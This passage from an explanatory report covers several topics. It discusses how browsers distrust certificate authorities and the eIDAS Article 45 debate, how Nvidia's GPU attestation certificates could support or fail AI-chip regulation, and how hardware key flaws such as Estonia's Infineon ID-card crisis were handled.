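| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | May 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | A similar pattern, which Google had observed over "months and years" |
| Firmaprofesional (Spain) | July 10, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | A hierarchy that mixed website certificates with other kinds |
| eMudhra (India) | October–November 2026 | November 16, 2026, for its remaining root | Weak keys and unconvincing answers about them |

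Entrust was one of the oldest authorities and ranked ninth or tenth by size in the 2018 study's figures. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traced its technical problems back to 2020 and noted that a few such problems matter little if an authority handles them well. Google decided to distrust Entrust because of how it had handled them, and didn't accuse it of helping an attacker or signing a certificate for an impostor. Entrust arranged to sell certificates from another authority, SSL.com, and early in 2025 sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

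Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock got only two months' notice before Chrome stopped trusting their new certificates. Google pointed out that their customers could delay switching by getting a new certificate just before the cut-off, but would have to change suppliers when it expired. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) also warned both authorities to keep following the rules or face faster removal. They still had a reason to comply, because their customers' existing certificates worked in Chrome and Google could end that too.

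Firmaprofesional's case was closer to an administrative lapse. The company admitted ignoring two requests for comments on draft rules and one for a progress report. By August 2026 it had moved all its public website certificates to DigiCert's systems, so it could keep serving its customers without a trusted root of its own.

Some roots are removed because their keys are old, not as a sanction. Under the schedule in Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, roots with keys from before 2006 lost their trust for websites in April 2025, and those with keys from 2006 and 2007 lost it a year later.

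### Eight weak keys at eMudhra

On October 17, 2026, a security researcher told the root programs that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. A private key is safe only if the computer that generates it starts from unpredictable numbers, and eMudhra's computer had used almost none. The researcher, whom *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) identifies only as Wayne, signed a short message with each of the eight keys as proof.

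Anyone with those keys could have impersonated any website. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* reports that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 UTC and had blocked all eight certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a similar block in Chrome, which took effect without an update or a restart. Apple followed on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20.

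Chrome then removed the root above the weak keys. According to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026), eMudhra at first estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates.

eMudhra blamed an error in a script and said it had found no evidence of misuse, as Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reports. It also announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates. That didn't save its other root in Chrome. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra's answers hadn't shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys.

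The Indian government formed a team to investigate, and officials said the effects on Indian websites were brief and limited, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026). The company's regulated electronic signature services, which don't depend on browsers in the same way, continued.

Browser makers had much less control over other software. Many programs that make secure connections, including command-line tools and apps, never receive a browser's blocklist. Jackson writes that Mozilla removed the root from NSS mainly to protect users of such programs, even though those users would lose access to some servers.

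Cross-signing adds to the problem. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, 2020) studied 225 million certificates and found cases in which a distrusted authority's certificates still had a valid chain through another authority's root. Software without a blocklist would accept those certificates.

### Backdating at WoSign and StartCom

Mozilla's distrust-after dates rely on authorities to date their certificates honestly. In 2016 WoSign and StartCom turned out not to have done so.

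The industry banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from January 1, 2016. Some customers still wanted them for old devices. Mozilla's investigators found that WoSign kept issuing them after the ban, backdated to December 2015. StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla, did the same in mid-2016 for Tyro, an Australian payments company.

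Backdating would also have defeated Mozilla's cut-off, which rejected WoSign and StartCom certificates with start dates after October 21, 2016. Mozilla therefore warned that if anyone found more backdating, it would immediately and permanently reject all certificates from both companies. This increased the penalty for cheating but did not change how Mozilla checked certificates.

Apple continued to accept existing certificates from one WoSign intermediate only if they had been in the public logs by September 19, 2016. WoSign couldn't get around this cutoff by backdating new certificates, because it couldn't backdate their log entries.

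Chrome's SCTNotAfter setting now does something similar for every authority that Google phases out. For eMudhra's remaining root, for example, Chrome checks whether the earliest receipt dates from November 16 or before. Since only the earliest receipt counts, one corrupt log operator could defeat this check, but that operator would risk its own place on Chrome's list. A contributor to *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum, recommended using such cut-offs to retire old roots as well, so that websites wouldn't all face one hard deadline.

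### Kazakhstan's interception certificate

In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate. Mozilla had earlier declined to add a Kazakh government root to its trusted list, so the government went to users directly.

The certificate let the state read encrypted traffic. When somebody in the capital opened Facebook, equipment in the network answered in Facebook's place with a false certificate signed with the government's key. The visitor's browser accepted it because the visitor had installed the root. The equipment then decrypted the traffic and forwarded it to Facebook over its own connection. Researchers found that the system targeted a few dozen domains, many of them social networks and email services. Certificate Transparency didn't help, because browsers don't require receipts for certificates under a root the user has added. Companies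 use such roots to inspect traffic on their own networks.

The government described the certificate as protection against fraud and cyberattacks. It stopped the interception in early August and said it had been a test. On August 21, Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate even for people who had installed it. The government tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and the same three companies and Microsoft blocked it within two weeks.

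The browser makers could stop Kazakhstan from reading the traffic, but they couldn't force it to let the traffic through. During both attempts, people who didn't install the certificate had trouble reaching the affected sites, and a government that controls the network can block a site outright. It can also promote a browser that trusts different certificate authorities. After sanctions made it hard for some Russian sites to get certificates from Western authorities in 2022, Russia set up its own authority, and the Russian company Yandex added it to its browser.

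### Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation

The European Union has used legislation instead. Its revised eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, in force since May 2024, provides for "qualified" website certificates. These name a website's legal owner, and national authorities supervise their issuers. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise the certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way.

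A companion provision, Article 45a, lets a browser maker take precautionary measures against an issuer's certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity affecting identified certificates. The browser maker must then notify the European Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's owner. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures.

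Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023, and Mozilla campaigned against it. They feared that a government could get an issuer it supervised to sign false certificates, then use them to spy on people anywhere in the EU. A browser maker would have to convince that government's supervisor before it could permanently remove the issuer, so users in every member state would depend on the least careful national supervisor. The critics also doubted the draft's benefit, since Chrome and Firefox had stopped showing company names in the address bar in 2019 after research suggested that users took little notice of them.

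Supporters, including the Commission and many European certificate companies, replied that people have a right to know which business is behind a website. The issuers already undergo audits and answer to public supervisors, and supporters argued that a few foreign companies should not be able to overrule those supervisors without giving evidence. They also denied that the law permits interception and pointed to its exception for security concerns.

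The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, leave browser makers free to secure websites and encrypt traffic with the technology they think best. A browser could therefore keep using its own root store to decide whether a connection is safe, and use the EU's list only to decide whose name to display. On that reading, a false qualified certificate could mislead a user about who owns a site but couldn't by itself help anyone intercept the connection.

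If regulators or courts read the duty more broadly, the exception in Article 45a would matter a lot. The exception would clearly cover eMudhra's eight weak keys. It would probably not have covered TrustCor, because nobody had found a bad certificate, and it might not have covered Entrust, which Google removed for a long record of broken promises. Browser makers could still react to a breach, but they would lose much of their power to act when their confidence in an authority declines.

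### Whose mandate?

The EU's supporters have a point about accountability. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which certificate authorities the web can use because people use their software, and no legislature gave them that power. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors.

Browser makers also use this power when no authority has misbehaved. On December 3, 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authority keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, on March 15, 2027, as part of the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Websites that depend on such a key have 102 days from the announcement to get a new certificate, or their visitors will see a full-page warning.

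The 2018 study raised another conflict of interest. It described Let's Encrypt as the work of a consortium that included the major browser vendors, and called them "essentially their own watchmen". Let's Encrypt still has to follow the public procedure, as it did when it reported in *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) that a sentence was missing from its policy document. But admitting to missing paperwork does an authority little harm, so the report is weak evidence of how browser makers would treat Let's Encrypt after a serious failure.

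Defenders of the root programs point first to their openness, but some programs are more open than others. Under its *Chrome Root Program Policy*, Google chooses authorities based on publicly available and verified information, and Mozilla debates applications on a public forum. Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2022), in *Certificate Root Stores*, found that Microsoft kept the final decision to itself and that Apple published the least about how it chose authorities.

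Another defence is that nobody has to accept a browser maker's list. A company can install a distrusted root on its own computers, and Chrome will accept it. This works for an internal website, but the library can't ask every reader to install a root certificate.

Competition between browsers doesn't seem to keep their makers in check. Website owners evidently choose authorities that every major browser accepts, which gives each large browser maker a veto. Purushothaman and colleagues compared the root stores of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla and found that only 123 of 503 root certificates were in all three, yet nearly all of the roughly 585,000 trusted website certificates in their data worked with all three. Users can't always avoid a browser maker's veto by changing browsers, either. Apple doesn't allow Chrome to use Google's root store on iPhones, so Apple's list applies there in both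 Safari and Chrome.

The best argument for private control is that governments have their own interests, as Kazakhstan demonstrated. Browser makers have been able to refuse governments, though some have done so more often than others. Purushothaman and colleagues counted 61 government root certificates in Microsoft's store, 11 in Apple's and 9 in Mozilla's. If each government could decide which authorities browsers had to accept, a website's security would depend on all of those governments.

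This argument is most persuasive in an emergency. No outside body could have reviewed the evidence about eMudhra's keys in the three hours Mozilla took to block them. The argument is less persuasive for a decision like the one on Entrust, because Google gave Entrust's customers more than four months' notice, enough time for an independent panel to hear an appeal.

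## How does a chipmaker vouch for an AI chip, and how could that go wrong?

Nvidia runs a certificate hierarchy for its data-centre chips that resembles a web authority's, with a root certificate, intermediate certificates and a server that reports revocations. The hierarchy supports confidential computing, a set of features that protect data on a chip from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia introduced these features with the H100, a GPU (the type of processor used to train and run AI models). The two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin, also have them, according to Red Hat (2026).

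Nvidia has published few technical details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) uses patents, open-source code and messages intercepted between an H100 and its software to work out how the chip proves its identity.

### Five certificates for one GPU

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it owns a certain H100. During manufacture, the factory burned a device identity key into fuses in the silicon. The key is permanent and unique to that chip, and only a security processor inside the chip can use it. Five certificates link the chip's reports to Nvidia:

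1. The root certificate, which Nvidia signed with its own root key.
2. A model certificate.
3. A provisioner certificate, whose key signs the certificates of individual chips.
4. The device identity certificate, for the key in the fuses.
5. The attestation certificate, for the key that signs the chip's reports.

The chip signs its reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its identity key. It derives the attestation key by combining its fused secret with hashes of its firmware, and uses the identity key to sign the attestation certificate. If the firmware changes, so does the attestation key.

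The regulator's verifier gets the last two certificates from the chip and the other three from Nvidia's driver, the software that operates the chip. It replaces the root certificate with a copy it already has, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It then checks the signatures and queries Nvidia's server to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

Next, the verifier requests a signed report. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the start-up firmware, which the verifier uses to download the matching reference files of expected hashes from Nvidia. Nvidia signs these files under a separate root. The chip passes only if the files allow every hash in the report.

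### Which checks can a regulator do alone?

Nvidia can also do all this itself through its Remote Attestation Service. The service takes a chip's report, fetches the reference files, checks for revocations, compares the hashes and returns a signed result, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia. The regulator would then need to check only Nvidia's signature on the result.

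This is convenient, but Nvidia would be judging its own chips. Nvidia also collects the chip's unique identity and the internet address the request came from, so it could learn which chips a regulator was checking and when.

A regulator could do some of the work without Nvidia:

| Step | Can a third party do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Send a random number and collect the report | Yes, if the chip's operator cooperates |
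| Check the signatures up to the root | Yes, with a saved copy of Nvidia's root certificate |
| Find out whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate | No, the answer comes from Nvidia |
| Compare the report with the reference files | Yes, but Nvidia writes the files |
| Find out what the approved firmware does | Mostly not, because most of it is secret |
| Confirm that nobody has a copy of the identity key | No |

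Intel runs its own verification service, which can compare the hashes without sending the report to Nvidia. The service still gets the reference files and revocation answers from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data on the customer's premises for networks cut off from the internet. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get access to it.

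Nvidia's *Integration Options* rates the remote service's security as "highest" and the other two options' as "high". A regulator should probably rank the remote service below the other two. Checking locally at least prevents Nvidia from reporting a pass for a chip that failed, and lets the regulator keep the evidence. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Users still have to trust the maker's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

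The revocation check is the weakest of the steps that depend on Nvidia, because a chipmaker can't revoke a false certificate it doesn't know about. DigiNotar had the same problem with the forged Google certificate.

### Boards and switches

An AI data centre also needs switches to connect its GPUs, and Nvidia certifies many of the switches' components separately. Nvidia lists the management controller, the processor and the switch chips in its GB200 switch trays among the parts that can produce signed reports.

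One of the signing keys is in a trusted platform module, a standard type of security chip. Nvidia (2026) describes four levels above and including that key:

- The Nvidia identity root signs an intermediate for the modules' identities.
- That identity intermediate, which Nvidia keeps at its headquarters, signs intermediates for provisioning facilities.
- A provisioning-facility intermediate certifies individual devices. Each manufacturing facility has several.
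- The device key signs the reports.

Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists one root, one second-level intermediate and four third-level intermediates for the newer Vera Rubin switch tray. Outsiders can therefore see part of the hierarchy, but the list doesn't show who has access to the keys.

Other parts of the GB200 tray rely on separate security chips, called external roots of trust. These chips' certificates all lead to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia (2026) states that "non-NVIDIA provided attestation certificates are not supported". A regulator that lost confidence in Nvidia couldn't load another organisation's certificates into the chips.

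Whether customers can add their own certificates to a chip is a design choice. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Customers would still have to rely on Nvidia at first to confirm that the key they were certifying was in a genuine card, unless they had another way to check.

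### A stolen or lost signing key

Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, lists three ways a manufacturer's certificate authority can fail. Someone else can get hold of its private key, the manufacturer can lose access to the key, or someone can make the authority sign a certificate it shouldn't.

Theft is the most obvious danger. A thief with the private key for a provisioner certificate could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and certify it as belonging to an H100. The computer could then sign reports containing the same hashes that Nvidia's reference files allow. Anyone who worked out eMudhra's eight weak keys could have done the equivalent with websites.

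A data-centre operator might use such certificates to hide that some of its declared chips had gone elsewhere. The regulator would see valid reports from the right number of chips, and would need other evidence to discover the fraud, such as a physical inspection or an identity missing from Nvidia's production records.

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips, but 100 of them exist only as forged identities. An inspector picks 300 identities at random and asks to test each chip on the regulator's own machine. The chance of picking at least one forged identity is about 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%.

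Nvidia has lost control of signing keys before, though not the keys for chip identities. After a February 2022 break-in, a criminal group leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other software. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reports that both had expired but could still make malicious software look genuine. An expiry date gives little protection if the software that checks signatures doesn't enforce it.

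Someone who has a chip may also be able to extract that chip's own key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) reports that researchers have done this with some AMD processors. This is a failure of the individual chip's protection, and the extracted key doesn't let anyone certify new chips.

If a manufacturer loses a signing key but nobody steals it, the certificates it has already issued remain genuine. But the manufacturer may no longer be able to sign new responses confirming that they haven't been revoked. Once the old responses expire, a verifier that requires current ones would reject every chip that depends on that key. Many chips would fail verification at about the same time, which would be disruptive but easy for a regulator to notice.

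### A careless factory or partner

Symantec let partners such as CrossCert approve certificates and relied on audits to check their work. A chipmaker may have to delegate too, because somebody has to give each chip a key and a certificate during production.

Richardson describes three ways to create the key:

- The chip generates it. The private key never has to leave the chip, but the chip needs a good source of random numbers. Researchers have broken keys from certified smart cards that lacked one.
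- Equipment in the factory generates it and installs it in the chip. Good random numbers are easier to ensure this way, but a worker or an intruder could copy the key.
- The chip and the manufacturer both derive it from a shared secret. The manufacturer is supposed to destroy its copy after certifying the public key.

Buyers can't tell from the finished chip whether anyone kept a copy of its key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists this among the things users of today's secure processors must take on trust. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that makers of processors with protected areas for sensitive data know either the attestation key or the secret behind it. Nvidia says that only the components themselves hold the keys in its GB200 switch trays, but an outsider can't test this directly.

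A careless facility could also certify too many devices. An employee might approve rejected chips or certify keys that aren't in any chip. The regulator would again see valid certificates, but this time they would all lead to that facility's intermediate certificate. If the regulator knew how many devices the facility had shipped, it could look for surplus certificates. CrossCert's bad certificates were easier to find because some named an organisation called "test", whereas a false chip certificate could contain an ordinary serial number.

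Using a separate intermediate certificate for each facility limits the damage. A regulator could reject certificates from one facility and keep accepting the rest, much as Firefox blocks individual intermediates. This would still hurt honest owners of chips from that facility, who, unlike website owners, couldn't get a replacement certificate from a competing issuer.

### False endorsement under pressure

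A chipmaker could also sign a false certificate on purpose. WoSign backdated certificates because customers wanted a type the industry had banned. A chipmaker might similarly help a large customer hide part of its computing from a regulator. A government could order a chipmaker to certify false identities, for example to conceal a military project from foreign inspectors.

Technical designs often assume that this won't happen. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which proposes a way to tie a protected virtual machine to a cloud provider's infrastructure, explicitly excludes fraudulent manufacturer certificates from the attacks it considers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), on confidential testing of AI models, says that users can be very confident if they trust that the manufacturer and cloud provider don't have enough incentive to collude against them.

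This assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents protected servers, because the chipmaker would gain little from spying on the bank and could lose many other customers. It is much less safe for a regulator, whose rules may limit what the chipmaker's largest customers can do with its products.

*Double Blind Evals* argues that the lowest layers of a processor's firmware are the same for every user, so a machine's operator can't use them to target a particular victim. This is a good defence against a dishonest operator, but not against a dishonest manufacturer, which could sign a false certificate for just one customer.

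The regulator would probably see nothing wrong in the reports. Even a physical inspection might miss the deception if the manufacturer had given the customer a copy of a real chip's identity key. The chip would pass when tested on the inspector's machine, and at other times a computer elsewhere could use the copied key to pose as that chip. The regulator might notice responses signed with the same key coming from two places at once, or learn of the arrangement from an employee. Kazakhstan's interception was easier to discover because the government had to ask the public to install its root certificate.

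A government might also order a chipmaker to revoke the certificates of genuine chips in a rival country. A foreign regulator would see the revocation but couldn't tell from it whether the chips were unsafe. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises customers to stop using a device or software with a revoked certificate chain and get a replacement, but export controls might make replacement impossible.

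### False reference measurements

In this case, the chip is genuine and reports its firmware accurately, but the manufacturer has misrepresented what that firmware does. Suppose a regulator relies on a chip to count the calculations it performs. The manufacturer could sign firmware that leaves some of them out and add that firmware's hash to its reference files. The hash reported by the chip would then match the reference files, but the regulator would receive a count that was too low.

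*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that if a chip's designer misstates the chip's performance, estimates of how much computing the chip has done will be wrong. The paper adds that the designer could abuse its usual power to sign firmware updates.

Web certificates don't vouch for the software a website runs, so the web has no close equivalent to a chipmaker vouching for a chip's firmware. The nearest comparison is TrustCor's claim about MsgSafe's encryption, which researchers could disprove by examining the service. They would have more trouble checking a similar claim about an H100, because most of the relevant firmware is secret.

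Gu and colleagues ran into this problem when they scanned the chip's control registers, small storage locations for its settings. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values. Without documentation, the researchers couldn't tell what most of them did or whether exposing them was dangerous. Hashes present a similar difficulty, because a verifier can compare two of them without knowing what either represents. A user raised this on Nvidia's developer forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

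This can go wrong even if the manufacturer is honest. The manufacturer might approve firmware with a serious flaw it hasn't found yet, or be slow to withdraw an old version. A chip running that firmware would keep passing until the manufacturer changed its files or the regulator set its own stricter rule.

### A genuine chip used dishonestly

Even if Nvidia makes none of these mistakes, a valid report gives little information about how the owner is using the chip. The report identifies the chip, its firmware and its configuration. An H100 with approved firmware can run a customer-service chatbot or help train a model that the law prohibits, and its report could be the same in both cases.

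The H100's confidential computing features require a processor with similar protections, made by another company such as Intel or AMD. That processor can sign its own report about the software in the virtual machine that uses the GPU. A regulator might be able to use this report to confirm that the machine was running an approved program, but it would also have to trust the second company's keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using these features for regulation still requires research and development.

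A chip's identity doesn't reveal its owner. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026), which uses phones' hardware keys to sign documents, notes that attestation ties a key to genuine hardware, not to a person. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry that links chips' public keys to ownership records. The records would have to be updated after every sale, and reports from registered chips wouldn't reveal chips the owner had never declared.

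A signature also doesn't show where a chip is. The IETF's (2021) draft guidance on checking network equipment explicitly excludes geographic location. An operator could receive a regulator's random number in one country, forward it to a chip in another, and send back the chip's signed reply, with both the signature and the random number correct.

A separate check can establish a chip's maximum distance from a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem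 closer.

This check also depends on the chipmaker's endorsement. If an operator had a forged identity or a copy of the chip's key, an ordinary computer near the server could reply in time while the chip was on another continent.

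## Have hardware makers' keys ever been distrusted?

Identity cards, login keys and phones also contain private keys, and whoever relies on those keys has to trust the companies that made the hardware. Governments and companies have rejected such keys before, sometimes hundreds of thousands at once. But no one in these systems is known to have rejected everything from one maker, as browsers did with DigiNotar.

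In the best-documented case, Estonia stopped accepting the keys in about 760,000 national identity cards in 2017 because the cards' chips had generated the keys badly.

### The flaw in Infineon's keys

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to government and business websites and to make legally binding signatures. Each card's chip holds private keys, and certificates link the matching public keys to the cardholder. Gemalto supplied the cards, and the German manufacturer Infineon made the chips.

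Czech researchers found that Infineon's chips generated weak RSA keys. In a 2,048-bit RSA key, the two secret factors of *n* are primes of about 1,024 bits each. Finding such large primes is slow work for a smart card, so Infineon used a shortcut, which the Estonian software company Cybernetica explains in a case study. Every prime had the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701, and only *k* and *a* varied.

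For example, if *M* were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by *M*, but a prime from Infineon's formula could leave only 12, because the remainders of the powers of 65537 repeat every 12 steps. With the real *M*, the formula excludes almost all primes.

An attacker who guesses the right remainder can compute the rest of the prime with a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith. The researchers replaced *M* with a smaller number that still gave this method enough information, which left about 17 billion (2^34) remainders to try. Breaking one key would take about 140 years on a single processor, or about seven weeks on 1,000 processors, and cost around $1,000 in electricity.

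An attacker needed only the victim's public key, and Estonia kept cardholders' certificates in a public repository. Someone who worked out the private key could sign as the victim without the card or its PIN.

### From the warning to the suspension

The researchers told the Estonian Information System Authority, the agency responsible for the state's computer security, about the flaw on August 30, 2017. It affected about 800,000 cards, held by more than half the population, according to the agency's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Before suspending the certificates, the state developed a way to renew them, which it released on October 25.

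On November 2 the cabinet endorsed a proposal from the police and the agency to block the certificates at the end of the next day. The government said on ID.ee (2017) that the flaw also affected other cards and computer systems around the world, so it had attracted international cybercrime networks. The prime minister knew of no identity theft but said the threat had become real. For the first weekend, the state reserved renewals for about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors and justice officials.

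Everyone else could then renew at a police service point, or at home with a card reader and a program on their own computer. The renewal system had technical problems from the start, and the police opened temporary service points in shopping centres. By early December, 327,000 people had renewed.

According to the final figures in the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), cardholders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, by the end of March 2018. The state then permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards. Most holders of these cards had not used them online for a year, and the cards remained valid as identity and travel documents.

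The agency said it knew of no abuse of the flaw. This is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker could break a key without leaving any trace on the card. But the attack was expensive enough that criminals would probably have chosen their victims carefully, so waiting two months was less risky than it would have been with the forged Google certificate.

### Why the state could replace the keys in place

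Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards themselves would have taken at least a year. The state would have had to choose a new chip, program and certify it, buy the cards, and hand them out through a limited number of police offices.

The state could repair the existing cards because the flaw affected only the way the chip generated RSA keys. The same chip could generate keys for elliptic curve cryptography, the family of methods that includes ECDSA. During a renewal, the card generated new elliptic curve keys, and the cardholder received new certificates for them. The private keys never left the card, as the rules for legally binding signatures required. The repair would have been much harder if the chip had supported only RSA. Cybernetica considered RSA keys of other lengths, but the chip couldn't generate 3,072-bit ones.

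The state also already had a system for updating cards over the internet. The University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* dates it to March 2016 and traces it to Google's decision that future versions of Chrome would reject older Estonian certificates, which had one bit in a non-standard form. The system worked, but it was not built for hundreds of thousands of cards at once. Other software was mostly ready for elliptic curves, because Estonia's phone-based login, mobile-ID, had switched to them some years earlier.

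Suspending certificates instead of revoking them also helped. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* notes that Estonia had this option, while other countries had to revoke theirs. Documents already signed stayed valid because each signature had a timestamp showing it predated the news of the flaw.

Estonia also had an advantage that a regulator of AI chips might lack. The certificates it suspended linked keys to people, and the state decided which certificates were valid, so it could certify a new key without permission from Infineon or Gemalto.

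This kind of repair works only while the chip supports a sound alternative. Quantum computers could break elliptic curve keys as well as RSA ones. Estonia's police expect to be ready for quantum-resistant cards by 2030, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026). They are preparing to introduce new chips for this, which suggests that updating the current ones won't be enough.

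### The dispute with Gemalto

The Estonian police board, which issues the cards, made several claims against Gemalto. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reports that one was for about €300,000. The contract required Gemalto to pass on important information immediately, but the board said Gemalto confirmed the flaw only on September 5, after the board asked about it.

The newspaper Postimees had obtained letters that gave a different account of events. According to its article *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions*, the researchers notified Infineon on February 1, 2017, and Infineon told Gemalto on June 14. Gemalto raised the matter the next day at a meeting with an Estonian police officer, and its representative spoke by phone that evening with the state's head of electronic identity for five minutes and 18 seconds. Austria had shut down similar cards on June 9, and Estonian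 agencies received letters about this ten days later.

If this account is right, the state can't blame Gemalto alone for the time lost that summer. Both later said they hadn't had enough concrete information to act on. Infineon's delay is harder to excuse, since it waited more than four months to tell Gemalto, which put Infineon's chips in national identity cards.

The board's largest claim, for €152 million, was instead over Gemalto generating the keys of more than 74,000 cards outside the chip, when the contract required each chip to generate its own. A board official said in ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* that Cybernetica's analysis showed this could only have been deliberate.

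*Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes how the public certificates exposed the practice. In several cases, Gemalto had put the same private key in different people's cards, so they could impersonate each other. Anyone who can compare the public keys of many chips can spot such duplicates, but this comparison would not detect a factory that secretly kept a copy of a key without putting it in a second card.

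The state didn't offer online renewal for these cards. About 12,500 of them were still in use, and ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* announced that their certificates would become invalid on June 1, 2018. Holders had to get a new card or switch to mobile-ID.

Gemalto said in a statement that it had been negotiating a settlement in good faith and regretted the lawsuit. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* reports that Gemalto eventually had to pay €2.2 million, about 1.4% of the largest claim.

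Gemalto also lost the contract for the next generation of cards, but not as a punishment. Estonia had signed with a competitor in April 2017, months before the crisis, according to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender*. The French company Thales now owns Gemalto and is supplying Estonia's newest cards under an eight-year agreement, as Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* reports.

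### FIDO's notices about login keys

A login key is a device, often a small USB stick, that people use to log in to websites. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, writes the technical standards for these devices and certifies individual models.

Suppose the town library wants its staff to use only certified device models. When a librarian registers a device, the device generates a key pair for the library's site and signs part of its reply with an attestation key that the manufacturer built in. Manufacturers put the same attestation key in large groups of devices, for example 40,000 at a time, according to *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023). The library can therefore check the make and model, but can't use the attestation key to track one person's device.

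To check the signature, the library needs the manufacturer's root certificate or another key it can start from. The FIDO Alliance collects this information in a metadata service, described in its *FIDO Metadata Service* (2018), so the library doesn't have to ask each manufacturer separately. Each model's entry also describes its security. Under the alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2020), the alliance's own security secretariat evaluates the required details at certification Level 1, the lowest, and an accredited laboratory evaluates them at higher levels.

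The service also publishes status notices. StrongKey's *Metadata Service*, the documentation for the company's login server, lists the possible notices. Some warn that someone has obtained a model's attestation key, that attackers can get users' own keys remotely or by handling the device, or that attackers can bypass the PIN or fingerprint check. Others announce an update or mark a model as revoked.

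A thief with a stolen attestation key could pass off a computer program as a certified device, but wouldn't learn the keys that genuine devices use to log in. The library could refuse new registrations of that model while its staff kept using the devices they had. However, a fake might have registered before the notice appeared. An answer on FIDO's developer mailing list, in *MDS Validations during Authentication* (2022), says websites should fetch the metadata about once a day and update the status of devices already registered.

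The alliance issues the notices, but each website decides what to do about them. It can refuse a model that the alliance still certifies, or ignore a warning altogether. The alliance therefore has much less power than a browser maker, which can block a certificate for all its users in a few hours. The alliance also has a conflict of interest, because its members include companies that make login keys.

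The alliance doesn't appear to have removed any manufacturer outright. Its notices apply to models, so the alliance would have to revoke every one of a manufacturer's models to remove it, and websites would still have to act on the notices.

### Google's list of revoked Android keys

Google has more direct control over Android phones. An app can request proof that a key is in a phone's secure hardware, where nobody can copy it. The phone returns a chain of certificates that leads to Google's root, as *I-HITL* (2026) describes.

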